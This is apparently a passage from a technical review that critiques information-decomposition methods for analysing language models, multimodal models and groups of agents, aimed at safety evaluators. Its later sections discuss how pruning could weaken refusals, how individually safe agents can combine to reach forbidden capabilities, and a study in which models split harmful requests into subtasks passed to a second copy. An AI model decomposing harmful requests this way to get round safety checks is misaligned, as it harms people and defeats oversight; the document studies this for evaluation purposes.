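Bouchaffra's pruning test is more informative. He removed the 20% of heads in each layer of GPT-2 that scored lowest on a measure combining the variety of a head's patterns with the information it shares with others. The model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts text better, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When he removed up to about 12% of heads, random removal sometimes did better. Shared information raises a head's score on his measure but lowers its synergy-minus-redundancy score, so beating random pruning doesn't by itself confirm the theory behind a ranking.

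### Uses for a safety evaluator

The map may help an evaluator decide where to look first, and calculating the scores requires no labelled data. If she has time to examine only part of a model, the interior layers are a reasonable place to start, though other evidence, including the rule-recognition test, already points to them. To learn what individual heads do, she could use a method that starts from labelled tasks. For example, *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks complex questions into smaller steps and studies which heads have a role in each kind of step.

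None of these studies measured harmful behaviour. The 60 prompts cover tasks such as correcting a sentence or writing a poem about a desert, and the performance tests use mathematics. A head's score is therefore not evidence of whether it contributes to harm. The closest link to a failure comes from *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), which connects certain heads to false statements by models that take both images and text. But its "synergy heads" are those that remain after excluding heads with little information and heads that favour one type of input, and the paper states that its score is not true synergy.

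The results are more directly relevant to pruning, in which developers remove parts of a model to make it cheaper to run. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest preserving the synergistic parts. In earlier studies, models lost little when researchers removed middle layers, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the tests required little integration. Similarly, if a model's refusals of dangerous requests depended on low-scoring heads, pruning those heads could weaken the refusals while leaving the mathematics scores almost unchanged. An evaluator should therefore repeat the safety tests on the pruned model, whichever ranking the developers used.

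## Reasoning steps and mixed inputs: detection tested against labels

A reader can label whether one step of an argument repeats another, or whether a question makes sense without its picture, so researchers can test PID as a detector against those labels. They can't check a ranking of attention heads this way, because nobody can tell by looking at a head whether it contributes synergy. So far, the clearest test has been of redundancy rather than synergy.

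### Scoring a step as repetitive

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often repeat themselves. Halder and colleagues built a method called SLIDER to find the repetitive steps. The target is the final answer, and the two sources are the current step and all the reasoning before it. One chain of reasoning is only one sample, so the method first has to create more:

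1. Split the chain into steps, usually at paragraph breaks.
2. Have a language model rewrite the problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers, keeping the same steps in the same order.
3. Convert the current step, the earlier text and the answer into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and sort these into ten clusters.
4. Count how often each combination of clusters occurs, and decompose the information with BROJA.
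5. Calculate the score, where Un is the unique information of the current step and η is a constant of at least 1:

Score = Red − η × max(Un, Syn).

A positive score marks the step as repetitive.

Halder and colleagues' simplest example calculates 3x, then 2y, then adds them to get 3x + 2y. With x and y drawn at random from the whole numbers below 100,000, the answer has an entropy of about 18.7 bits, and 3x or 2y alone provides only about 2.1 of those bits. At least 14.5 bits are therefore synergy under any definition with non-negative atoms. SLIDER can't measure that much, because ten clusters hold at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, but its estimate of the synergy between the 3x and 2y steps was still high. It fell, as expected, when they added random errors to one of the steps.

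The text before the addition step already determines the answer, so an exact measurement would count all the information in that step as redundant and the score would mark it as repetitive, even though it produces the answer. The same is true of any correct deduction from earlier text. In practice, SLIDER can tell a calculation from a repetition only because its embeddings and clusters blur the exact numbers, so it tends to find a lot of unique information in the step that first states the answer.

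Coarse measurements also make some verdicts fragile. In one problem, a man runs a certain distance on five days a week at 10 miles an hour, and the model has to calculate his weekly hours. It does so, then checks the result by calculating the hours per day and multiplying by five. Halder and colleagues count this check as repetitive, using η = 1.25. From the atoms they report, the score is 0.15 with ten clusters but −0.01 with twenty, so the verdict flips. They call the overall pattern stable, which is true in the sense that redundancy remains the largest atom. (A check by another route is also not a waste of time, whatever its score.)

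### The test on PRMBench

Halder and colleagues took their labels from *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of mathematical solutions with flawed steps. GPT-4o created the flaws by editing correct solutions. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the whole benchmark and accepted over 92% of the edits as correct. One class of flaw is redundant steps, which a reader could delete without affecting the solution. This class has 758 solutions, which average 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 are flawed.

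| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SLIDER's score | 61.91% |
| Similarity between the embeddings of the step and the earlier text | 51.60% |
| Information gain: how much the step reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token | 48.38% |

Halder and colleagues set the threshold for each method on separate labelled examples, which is good practice and rare in this field. SLIDER's lead of more than 10 points over the two baselines is real progress, but its accuracy is low. If every step counts equally, a detector that never flagged anything would score about 87%. The baselines score close to 50%, so the redundant steps as a group probably had the same weight as the other steps, in which case guessing would score 50%. An accuracy of 62% on both kinds of step would mean catching 1.2 of the 2 redundant steps in a typical solution and wrongly flagging about 5 others.

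The small number of samples may be part of the reason, since fifty variants have to fill a table with 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells. Even if the clusters were equally common and independent of one another, each source would appear to give about 1.2 bits of information about the answer, and both together about 2.8 bits. The threshold can compensate for an error that is the same for every step, but not for one that varies from step to step.

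It's also unclear how much the decomposition contributes to the gain. Neither baseline uses the numerical variants, so the variants alone might explain it. A better comparison would be the conditional mutual information between the current step and the answer, given the earlier text, calculated from the same clusters. This equals the current step's unique information plus synergy and needs no redundancy function.

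Halder and colleagues also compared the number of flagged steps in each solution with the solution's length. On GSM8K, the rank correlation was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. On harder competition problems, it was between 0.75 and 0.89. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare averages over groups of solutions of similar length, which hides most of the variation between individual solutions. Longer solutions also tend to have more steps to flag, so the count would rise with length even if the detector flagged steps at random. Comparing length with the share of steps flagged would have been more informative.

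The count of flagged steps may still be useful for choosing training data. Halder and colleagues fine-tuned a model on solutions with fewer flagged steps. The model wrote shorter solutions, and its accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%. But choosing the shorter solutions for training might have worked as well.

None of this tests synergy against labels. Synergy enters the score only as a subtracted term, and a low score doesn't imply synergy because unique information also lowers it.

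### Image and question as two sources

Vision-language models take an image and a text, which are the two natural sources. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, decomposed the information that the image and the question give about the model's choice in multiple-choice tests. They ran each model three times per question: with both inputs, with random noise in place of the question, and with noise in place of the image. They then used a small neural network to approximate the BROJA minimisation. The target is the model's answer, whether or not it is correct, so the calculation needs no labels.

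They analysed 26 models on four benchmarks. The correlations in the table are across models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Synergy | Correlation of synergy with accuracy | Correlation of synergy with accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | General visual reasoning | High | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | High | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | Relations between objects | Low | 0.36 | 0.46 |
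| PMC-VQA | Medical images | Low | 0.43 | 0.40 |

On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, the models relied more on information unique to the text. Model families also differed consistently. The Qwen-VL and InternVL models had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on text.

Removing the image confirms that models with more synergy depend more on the image, but not that they combine it with the text in any demanding way, because this also removes any information the image provides alone. Xiu and colleagues found little information unique to the image, but the format of the test may explain that. Suppose a picture shows either a cat or a dog, and the options are "A: cat, B: dog" or the reverse, with all four combinations equally likely. The picture alone gives no information about whether the right letter is A or B, and neither does the order of the options, but together they determine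 it. As with the exclusive-or gate, there is 1 bit of synergy, even though the model only has to recognise the animal and pick the matching letter.

### Questions that need both inputs

A better test would use questions with labels for what they require. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoPID*, had Claude Opus 5 sort benchmark questions into four types and reviewed the results by hand. Their synergy measure compares how much a model's internal state reveals about the correct answer when image and text belong together and when they don't. It covers only the part of that state that lies outside the main directions of the image and text representations. They averaged over 22 models and 11 benchmarks:

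| What the question requires | Synergy relative to total information |
|---|---|
| The text alone is enough | 2.24 |
| The text suggests an answer, but the image is needed to be sure | 3.27 |
| Looking at the image | 3.56 |
| Combining facts in the text with the image | 3.55 |

The measure separates questions that need the image from those that don't. An evaluator would care more about whether a question requires combining facts or only looking at the image, and the measure fails to separate these. This failure is expected, since a mismatched image ruins the answer to both kinds of question. The numbers also aren't shares in the PID sense, because no share can be 3.56 times the total.

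Kim and colleagues then amplified the image-specific part of the models' representations. Accuracy rose most on the questions that require combining inputs, from 64.9% to 74.5%. But when they used one fixed rule to choose the settings, three models from one family gained 22 to 45 points on average and the other 19 gained 0.8. The intervention also changes the image-specific part, so it doesn't test the synergy measure.

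Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found a way around the problem with the cat and the dog. They keep the question fixed and use video and audio as the sources, so the model always knows what it has to answer. Their test has questions about music videos that should require both watching and listening:

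| Model | Unique to video (bits) | Unique to audio (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Synergy is only 10–13% of the total, and Fang and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at combining the two inputs. But accuracy barely drops without the sound, so many of these questions may instead not really need it. The "requires both" label therefore needs testing too.

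The interventions support part of this account. Pairing questions with the wrong video reduced accuracy more than pairing them with the wrong audio, which fits the larger share for video. In one example, synergy in the late layers fell when the question changed from whether the violin was playing the high pitch to which instrument was playing, while the video and sound stayed the same.

Fang and colleagues also repeated the image-and-question analysis on 20 models. Their results broadly agreed with those of Xiu and colleagues, but they used the same estimator, so any error in it would affect both studies. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned models with more weight on examples where the model seemed able to combine image and text but didn't. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then scored 64.3% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 62.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma 3 12B, which had little synergy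 to begin with, did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 54.3% instead of 56.2%.

A different choice of sources can reverse the finding that models use synergy. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, used the internal representations of the image and the question as sources at each layer of two LLaVA models. By the last layers, about 82% of the information was unique to the question's representation. But that representation by then contains much of what the image showed, so "unique to language" doesn't mean the model ignored the picture. The amounts are also implausible, because they average 22 bits in total, enough to distinguish about five million equally likely answers. Wu and colleagues report synergy below 2%, but their table gives about 6%.

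They tested their account by blocking the route from image to question, which they expected to raise image-unique information, synergy and total information. All three rose in only two of the six tasks they highlight as showing strong responses, and synergy fell in two others.

### Harmless inputs that are harmful together

A photo of a high ledge and the question "Should I do a handstand here?" are each harmless alone, but an encouraging reply to the two together could get someone killed. Safety researchers already have labelled cases like this. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses SIUO, a dataset in which image and text are each safe but can lead to an unsafe output together, and *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) includes a category of such cases. *SafeGRPO* (2025) uses separate safety ratings for the image, the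 text and the combination.

An evaluator could use the image and the question as sources, as Xiu and colleagues do, but the target would have to be whether the reply was harmful, because almost any question about a picture produces synergy about the answer. This target also suits their estimator, which requires a fixed list of outcomes.

She couldn't run the calculation on harmful pairs alone, because if every reply is harmful, the target never varies and every atom is zero. She would also have to pair the same photos with other questions and the same questions with other photos. Suppose half the photos show a ledge, half the questions are about handstands, and the model gives a harmful reply only when a ledge photo is paired with a handstand question. This is an AND gate, which has synergy, but each input is also informative on its own, so a test of single inputs would detect part of the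 risk.

She should also check that the harm can't be detected from the text alone. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that models did well on widely used multimodal safety tests after safety training on text alone, so a high score on such a test is no evidence that a model can recognise a dangerous combination of inputs.

For a single harmful reply, an evaluator can use a simpler method than PID: replace the photo and keep the question, then replace the question and keep the photo. If the harm disappears both times, it depended on the combination. PID might still help compare models over thousands of pairs, but none of these studies calculated synergy about harm or checked a synergy score against labels like those in SIUO.

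Such a score could also miss harmful answers. Xiu and colleagues describe a question asking which US state a map shows. Gemma 3 strongly favoured Vermont when given only the text, and correctly chose Massachusetts when it also had the map. The measured synergy was still zero, because the method treated the image as overriding the text. If the new answer had been harmful, a search for high synergy would have missed it.

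## Groups of language-model agents

In a group of agents, each source is a separate model that chooses its own actions, rather than one of several inputs to a single model, such as a photo and a question. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used PID to look for joint behaviour in groups of ten agents. The agents only guessed numbers, so the study measured coordination and not harm. By contrast, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) studies biases that groups of language models develop and single models lack.

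### A guessing game without communication

In each round, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents then learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing.

Groups usually fail when all their agents respond in the same way. In a web summary of the study, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If every agent guesses 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If every agent then guesses 6, the sum is 60, which is too high, and the group can alternate between the two forever. To reach 55, some agents must guess higher than others, for example five guessing 5 and five guessing 6.

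Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. All three told the agents to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The plain prompt added nothing else. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt, named after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds, kept the personas and asked each agent to consider what the others might guess and to adjust its own guess to complement the group. Agents that take on different roles under this prompt are partly following instructions, so their roles are less spontaneous than the web summary suggests.

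### Pairs, triplets and the group's error

Riedl describes each agent's guess by its distance from an equal share of the target, and the group's state by its total error, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target. He then runs three tests on how these values change from one round to the next.

The pairwise test takes the current moves of two agents as the sources and their joint next moves as the target. Riedl calculates the synergy with I_min for all 45 pairs in a group and uses the median. The macro test is Ψ, with the group's error as the macro variable. The triplet test asks how well three agents' current moves predict the group's next error, and how much the third agent adds to the best pair:

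I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

G₃ = I₃ − the most that any two of the three predict.

He again takes the median, this time over 120 triplets. I₃ is ordinary mutual information, so a high value could consist entirely of information that all three agents share. G₃ can also be positive without synergy if the third agent has unique information.

All of these calculations use only two bins, low and high, for each variable. The runs are too short for much more detail, because a group stops playing when it hits the target, and about 23% of groups did so before round ten. Even with two bins, the pairwise test divides the nine transitions in a ten-round run among 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of current and next moves. With three bins there would be 81. The drawback of using two bins is that an error of 1 and an error of 100 can fall in the same bin, and an exact hit has no bin of its own.

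Sparse data like these produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compares each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of its data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's error the same but leaves no agent with a consistent role. Another rearranges the data in time. For some tests he also subtracts the median score of the shuffled data and calls the result bias-corrected.

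### What changed with the prompt

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Corrected Ψ above zero, p-value | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Corrected I₃ above zero, p-value | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

For each prompt, the p-values in the last two rows come from tests on all 200 groups. Groups scored higher on Ψ than their shuffled data did under every prompt, and Riedl concludes that groups of language models have the capacity for emergence. Only the theory-of-mind prompt produced a clearly positive I₃, which he interprets as a change from chaos to stable coordination.

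In the main analysis, the theory-of-mind prompt had the weakest evidence of synergy on both tests, although the web summary describes both synergy scores as significantly elevated with this prompt. Ψ from the first ten rounds alone gave the opposite ranking, with a significant result only for the theory-of-mind prompt. I₃ clearly increased, but it requires no decomposition. G₃ was close to zero under this prompt, so the third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair. Riedl describes the stable state as informationally redundant.

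"Stable" may also be too generous. If a group alternates between 5s and 6s, each agent's current move determines whether the next error is low or high, so I₃ is 1 bit even though the group never hits the target.

The correction can hide this kind of failure. The time shuffle, as described in the paper's appendix, cuts a run into blocks of two rounds and rearranges them. In the oscillating group, every block is a round of 5s followed by a round of 6s, so rearranging the blocks changes nothing. The shuffled data also score 1 bit, so the corrected I₃ is zero. The near-zero scores for the plain and persona prompts could therefore come from regular oscillation as well as from chaos.

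Riedl also tested whether agents differed consistently from one another, for example whether one usually guessed high. More groups showed such differences when agents had personas, and still more did with the theory-of-mind prompt. This test uses a standard regression model and no information theory.

### Two agents that never interact

The pairwise test has a more basic problem: because its target is both agents' next moves, it can find synergy between agents that never communicate. Across many pairs of agents that each repeat a random first move forever, the current and next moves form a two-bit copy, so I_min and MMI both give 1 bit of synergy. Within a single run, these agents would score zero, since a move that never changes has no entropy. But synergy appears even within a single run if each agent independently keeps its last move nine times out of ten and switches otherwise. Each agent's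 current move then gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about its own next move, and the two together give 1.062 bits about both next moves. The synergy is 0.531 bits under I_min and MMI, approaching 1 bit as switches become rarer, and zero under BROJA.

A good null model should give these agents the same score as the real data, so that nothing remains after the correction. For a long run, the shuffles give the following values:

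| How the data are shuffled | Synergy in shuffled data | Left after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shift each agent's moves in time by a different amount | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Swap moves between the agents within each round | 0.43 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Rearrange blocks of two rounds, with both agents together | 0.14 bits | 0.39 bits |

Shifting each agent separately in time works because it changes only the timing between agents and leaves each agent as repetitive as before. Rearranging blocks breaks up half of the transitions, so the shuffled agents are less repetitive than the real ones. An evaluator would then find 0.39 bits of "synergy" between two agents that have never had contact.

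Riedl describes the time shuffle in two ways. In the main text, it shifts the data in time and preserves each agent's own dynamics, which would remove the false synergy. In the appendix, it rearranges blocks for all agents jointly, and so would not remove it. If the appendix is right, the pairwise results could reflect agents' tendency to stay near their last guess.

One of Riedl's follow-up experiments makes this explanation more plausible. He repeated the study with four other models, including Qwen3, a reasoning model that often got stuck deliberating about what the other agents were doing, so he added a line to its prompt telling each agent to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once. Qwen3 then had by far the strongest pairwise result of the four, with p-values below 10⁻⁹ under all three prompts. Qwen3 may differ from the other models for other reasons, but an instruction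 to repeat the last guess would produce false synergy under I_min.

Riedl's other checks don't rule out false synergy. He removed linear trends from each agent's guesses, but an agent can be repetitive without any trend. He also repeated the pairwise test with MMI, which he calls conservative, but MMI never gives less synergy than I_min, so the repeat can't expose false synergy either.

Even separate time shifts would not rule out a shared response to feedback. All ten agents receive the same feedback, so they may all lower their guesses after "too high" without responding to one another. Shifting them by different amounts destroys this common pattern, so the real data would still score differently from the null. Riedl addresses this by simulating an agent that follows binary search, subtracting its behaviour from the data and testing what is left. In the three-bin version of this analysis,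 the pairwise synergy was no longer significant for the plain prompt (p = 0.999) or the persona prompt (p = 0.896), but it remained significant for the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.025).

This is the study's best evidence that one prompt produced coordination beyond a common response to feedback, but it is fragile. When Riedl used three bins but removed only straight-line trends, the result reversed, with the plain and persona groups passing and the theory-of-mind groups failing (p = 0.991). He attributes that failure to sparse data, which is possible, but the positive result came from the same sparse data.

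### Can the test detect synergy in one group?

An evaluator usually wants to know about one particular system. On the macro test, about 3.5% of the groups (21 of 600) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance. Ψ therefore did not detect emergence in individual groups.

The evidence comes from pooling the groups with Fisher's method, which combines k independent p-values into one number:

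F = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

If there is no effect and the null model is right, F averages 2k. For 600 groups, that is 1,200, with a standard deviation of about 49. If every group had a p-value of 0.2, each would contribute 3.22, and F would be 1,931, about 15 standard deviations above the average. The pooled result would be highly significant even though no single group came close to significance. Riedl's pooled p-value, below 10⁻¹⁶, is compatible with a pattern like this, in which most groups score slightly higher than their shuffled data.

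The pooled p-value depends heavily on the groups whose own p-values are not below 0.05. With Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of his two Llama models, 3.3% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1.000.

A pooled p-value that high suggests a problem with the null model. If shuffling only removed synergy, real groups would score at least as high as shuffled ones, but these groups must have scored systematically lower. One likely reason is that shuffling can destroy information the agents share. Ψ subtracts this information once for every agent that has it, so destroying it raises the score.

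Pooling can show that real groups differ from shuffled ones on average, but not which groups are responsible or whether the difference is synergy. If the null model is wrong, adding groups makes the pooled result more significant without correcting the error, because the error pushes every group in the same direction.

A positive corrected Ψ means that a group scored higher than its shuffled data, so its uncorrected Ψ could still have been negative. With two bins, the group's error has at most 1 bit of entropy, so Ψ can't exceed 1 bit, yet some groups score as high as 4.9 bits after correction. The shuffled versions of those groups must have scored far below zero, which can happen in short runs because chance inflates each of the ten terms that Ψ subtracts. The median corrected score was 0.19 bits, and it fell to 0.07 when Riedl removed linear trends.

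The pairwise test flagged more groups, about 32% overall. Nobody knows how many of these flags were correct, because the experiment included no groups known to lack coordination. Riedl could create some by taking one agent from each of ten groups with the same target and combining their moves as if they had played together. If the test flagged only about 5% of these artificial groups, the 32% would be much more convincing.

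### Did synergy help the groups succeed?

The three prompts made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target. The other models give a mixed picture:

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: theory of mind | Pooled p-value for Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
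| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

Personas helped at least slightly in all four models. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction to the personas helped only Llama 3.1 70B, by two percentage points. Gemini had the highest success rate under every prompt, but the macro test showed no pooled evidence of synergy for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least 80% of groups had agents that differed consistently, but few of those groups found the target.

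Riedl then looked for a link between synergy, redundancy and success among the GPT-4.1 groups. Groups that fail keep playing and have more time to develop coordination, so he measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds and gave extra weight to groups that resembled the ones that had already finished. Neither quantity predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). In a model of this kind, a one-unit increase in redundancy multiplies the effect of synergy on the odds of success by e⁰·²⁴ ≈ 1.27, and vice versa.

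Riedl interprets this as evidence that a group needs both a common goal and complementary roles. But the interaction could also partly measure how steadily agents behave, and steady agents might well be easier to coordinate with. This is possible because the two independent agents' redundancy and synergy under MMI are both 0.531 bits, and both rise when the agents become more repetitive.

He also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improves success by increasing synergy. The estimated indirect effect was about 3 percentage points (0.034, p = 0.053). He calls this result marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. He randomised only the prompt, so something else the prompt changed could have raised both synergy and success.

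### A person and an AI as a group of two

The human-AI example in Riedl and Rosas avoids many of these problems because the outcome was whether people correctly answered questions with known answers. The data come from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which reanalysed the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants first worked alone and then chatted with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

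People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. The gain with Llama is striking because simply copying its answers would usually have made people less accurate than they were alone.

Riedl and Rosas's argument by elimination depends on questions the AI can't solve. People still improved on these questions, although the AI's unique information should be close to zero.

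The trouble is that the same step removes the synergy. Let H be whether the person's own answer is right, A whether the AI's answer is right, and Y whether the final answer is right. If A is always "wrong", it is a constant, and learning a constant tells nobody anything. So

I(H, A; Y) = I(H; Y).

By the PID equations, the difference between these two quantities is the AI's unique information plus the synergy:

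Un(A) + Syn = I(H, A; Y) − I(H; Y) = 0.

If the atoms are non-negative, both must be zero. The step for redundancy has the same flaw. Riedl and Rosas consider questions so hard that people working alone almost never answer them correctly, but H is then nearly constant too. On questions that neither partner can solve alone, every atom is close to zero, no matter how much better they do together.

The argument fails because it treats a gain in accuracy as an amount of information. If people working with an AI answered every question correctly, Y would never vary. Its entropy would then be zero, so the team would have no synergy.

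Riedl and Rosas could instead define A as the full text of the AI's messages. The messages vary even if the AI's final answer is always wrong, so synergy becomes possible again. But the AI's unique information is then no longer close to zero, because a message with a wrong answer can contain the right formula, which may be all a reader needs to get the right answer.

"Can't solve" is also a loose description, because Riedl and Weidmann count a question as unsolvable if the AI's accuracy on it, tested alone, is not above 50%. A person who would be right 30% of the time alone would gain 0.65 in log-odds just by copying an AI that is right 45% of the time. The measured gain on the unsolvable questions was 0.80. Real questions vary, so this example doesn't show that people merely copied, but the measured gain doesn't rule it out.

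Riedl and Rosas add that people whose prompts showed no sign of theory of mind got no benefit from the AI, as expected if the gain requires real engagement. But the estimate was −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which includes a benefit nearly as large as the average gain on the unsolvable questions.

### The separate estimate

A footnote in Riedl and Rosas points to a better argument, a formal decomposition by Riedl and Weidmann. It uses 3,038 trials from 343 participants who had to give a provisional answer before they could chat with the AI, so each trial has a value for H, A and Y on the same question. A is 1 if the AI's accuracy on the question is above 50% and 0 otherwise. The calculation includes both kinds of question, so A varies.

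Riedl and Weidmann used BROJA, which gives the same result as MMI here. To correct for chance, they shuffled the final outcomes among questions of similar difficulty and subtracted the average score from the shuffled data. The synergy was positive overall and on the medium and hard questions. The human-AI data therefore contain synergy in the technical sense, although the argument by elimination does not establish it.

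The meaning of that synergy is less clear. The AI's unique information came out as zero, so the synergy equals I(A; Y | H), the information that the AI's ability on a question adds about Y once we know whether the provisional answer was right. Riedl and Weidmann state this equation, which confirms that a constant A gives no synergy. It also means that synergy will appear whenever people sometimes keep their own answer and sometimes take the AI's.

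A person who flips a coin to choose between their own answer and an AI's can still produce synergy. If the person and the AI are each right half the time, independently, then knowing whether one of them is right gives 0.189 bits about whether the submitted answer is right, and knowing it for both gives 0.5 bits. Under BROJA and MMI, the synergy is therefore 0.5 − 0.189 = 0.311 bits. By the same calculation, a person who always recognises the right answer when either partner has it gets 0.5 bits of synergy. The coin flipper gets more than half as much synergy as this perfect judge without using judgement or gaining accuracy.

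Riedl and Weidmann anticipated this objection and examined the 1,395 trials in which the person's provisional answer differed from the AI's. They calculated how often people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they adopted a right answer from the AI when their own was wrong. These two rates add up to 1 for someone who flips a coin, always copies the AI or never copies it. The observed sum was 1.47, and most of the excess remained after they allowed for the crude coding of A. People could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

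This check is stronger evidence of real collaboration than the positive synergy, and it needs no redundancy function. It shows that people choose well between two answers, but not whether a person and an AI can work out an answer that neither had.

Riedl and Weidmann offer two kinds of evidence that they can. The first comes from comparing their chat data with an earlier experiment, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's fixed answer and explanation without being able to chat with it. On all 23 questions that this AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people working alone. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that the gains on unsolvable questions in the chat data come from conversation. But the fixed AI was wrong every time on those 23 questions, while the chatbots could be right up to half the time on theirs, so the experiments differ in more than whether people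 could talk to the AI.

The other kind comes from a statistical model that predicts how each person and each AI would do alone on every question. On questions that both would more likely get wrong than right, people working with the AI beat the more accurate of the two by 4.6 percentage points (interval 0.9 to 8.1). Choosing well between two independent answers could still explain that. A stricter standard is the chance that at least one partner would be right alone, which is the best that choosing can achieve. The most skilled collaborators exceeded it by 7.0 points (interval 0.2 to 13.5). That interval almost includes zero, and the model estimated their skill from the same joint answers, which makes a high score less surprising. This result is still the most direct evidence in the study that some pairs produced right answers that neither partner would have reached alone.

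## Agents that are safe alone and unsafe together

If a person and an AI can reach a right answer that neither would have reached alone, two agents might also cause harm that neither would have caused alone. Two papers from 2026 prove that this can happen even if each agent is completely safe by itself.

### Two proofs

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule lists capabilities that together unlock another one. A system is safe if no chain of rules unlocks a forbidden capability. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule:

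- One agent has capability u₁.
- Another agent has capability u₂.
- Having both u₁ and u₂ unlocks f, which is forbidden.

Neither agent can reach f alone, but together they can by pooling their capabilities. For example, an agent that can read private files and an agent that can email outsiders could together leak the files. This couldn't happen if every rule needed only one capability, because whenever the pair could reach f, at least one of the agents could already reach it alone.

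Spera admits that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. The proof still shows that testing agents individually can't guarantee that a pair is safe, however good the tests are.

Joint requirements are also common in practice. Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools and found at least one in 42.6% of them. Most were probably as harmless as the one in Spera's example of a travel assistant, which can book a flight only after it has both a price and visa clearance. The figure does not measure how often such combinations are dangerous.

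In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct two families of agents. Agent αᵢ sends its partner the number i and stops. Agent βⱼ runs a dangerous program if it receives the number j, and otherwise stops. Alone, αᵢ never runs a program and βⱼ never receives a number, so both are safe. Together, they are unsafe exactly when i = j.

No list of approved agents can sort these pairs correctly. The pairs α₁ with β₂ and α₂ with β₁ are safe, so all four agents would have to be on the list. But that would also allow α₁ with β₁, which is unsafe. Leaving every β off the list would be more cautious, but it would rule out many safe pairs.

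"Safe alone" is a weak condition here, because βⱼ already contains the dangerous program. An evaluator could find it by sending βⱼ test messages, although with a million possible numbers she might need a million attempts. Franco and Gershenson also construct a pair in which neither agent runs the dangerous program, whatever messages it receives. One agent encodes the input, and the other decodes it and does the rest of the computation. Each agent counts as safe because they call a program dangerous only if it gives the same output as a known dangerous program for every input. The decoding agent's program can do everything the dangerous one does, with relabelled inputs, so an evaluator who looked at the consequences would probably reject it.

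They also point out that an evaluator can treat a finite system as one larger agent and test that. This is difficult because the larger agent can have so many states. Seven agents with 1,000 possible states each can form a system with up to 10²¹.

### Harm under delegation

The proofs show that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but not how often this happens with real models. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests that were easy to split into subtasks. Each model worked alone and then in a pair, where one copy received the request and could pass instructions to a second copy that saw only those instructions. The table gives the number of tasks out of 49.

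| Model | Completed alone | Second copy completed its instructions | Instructions kept the harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 14 | 1 |
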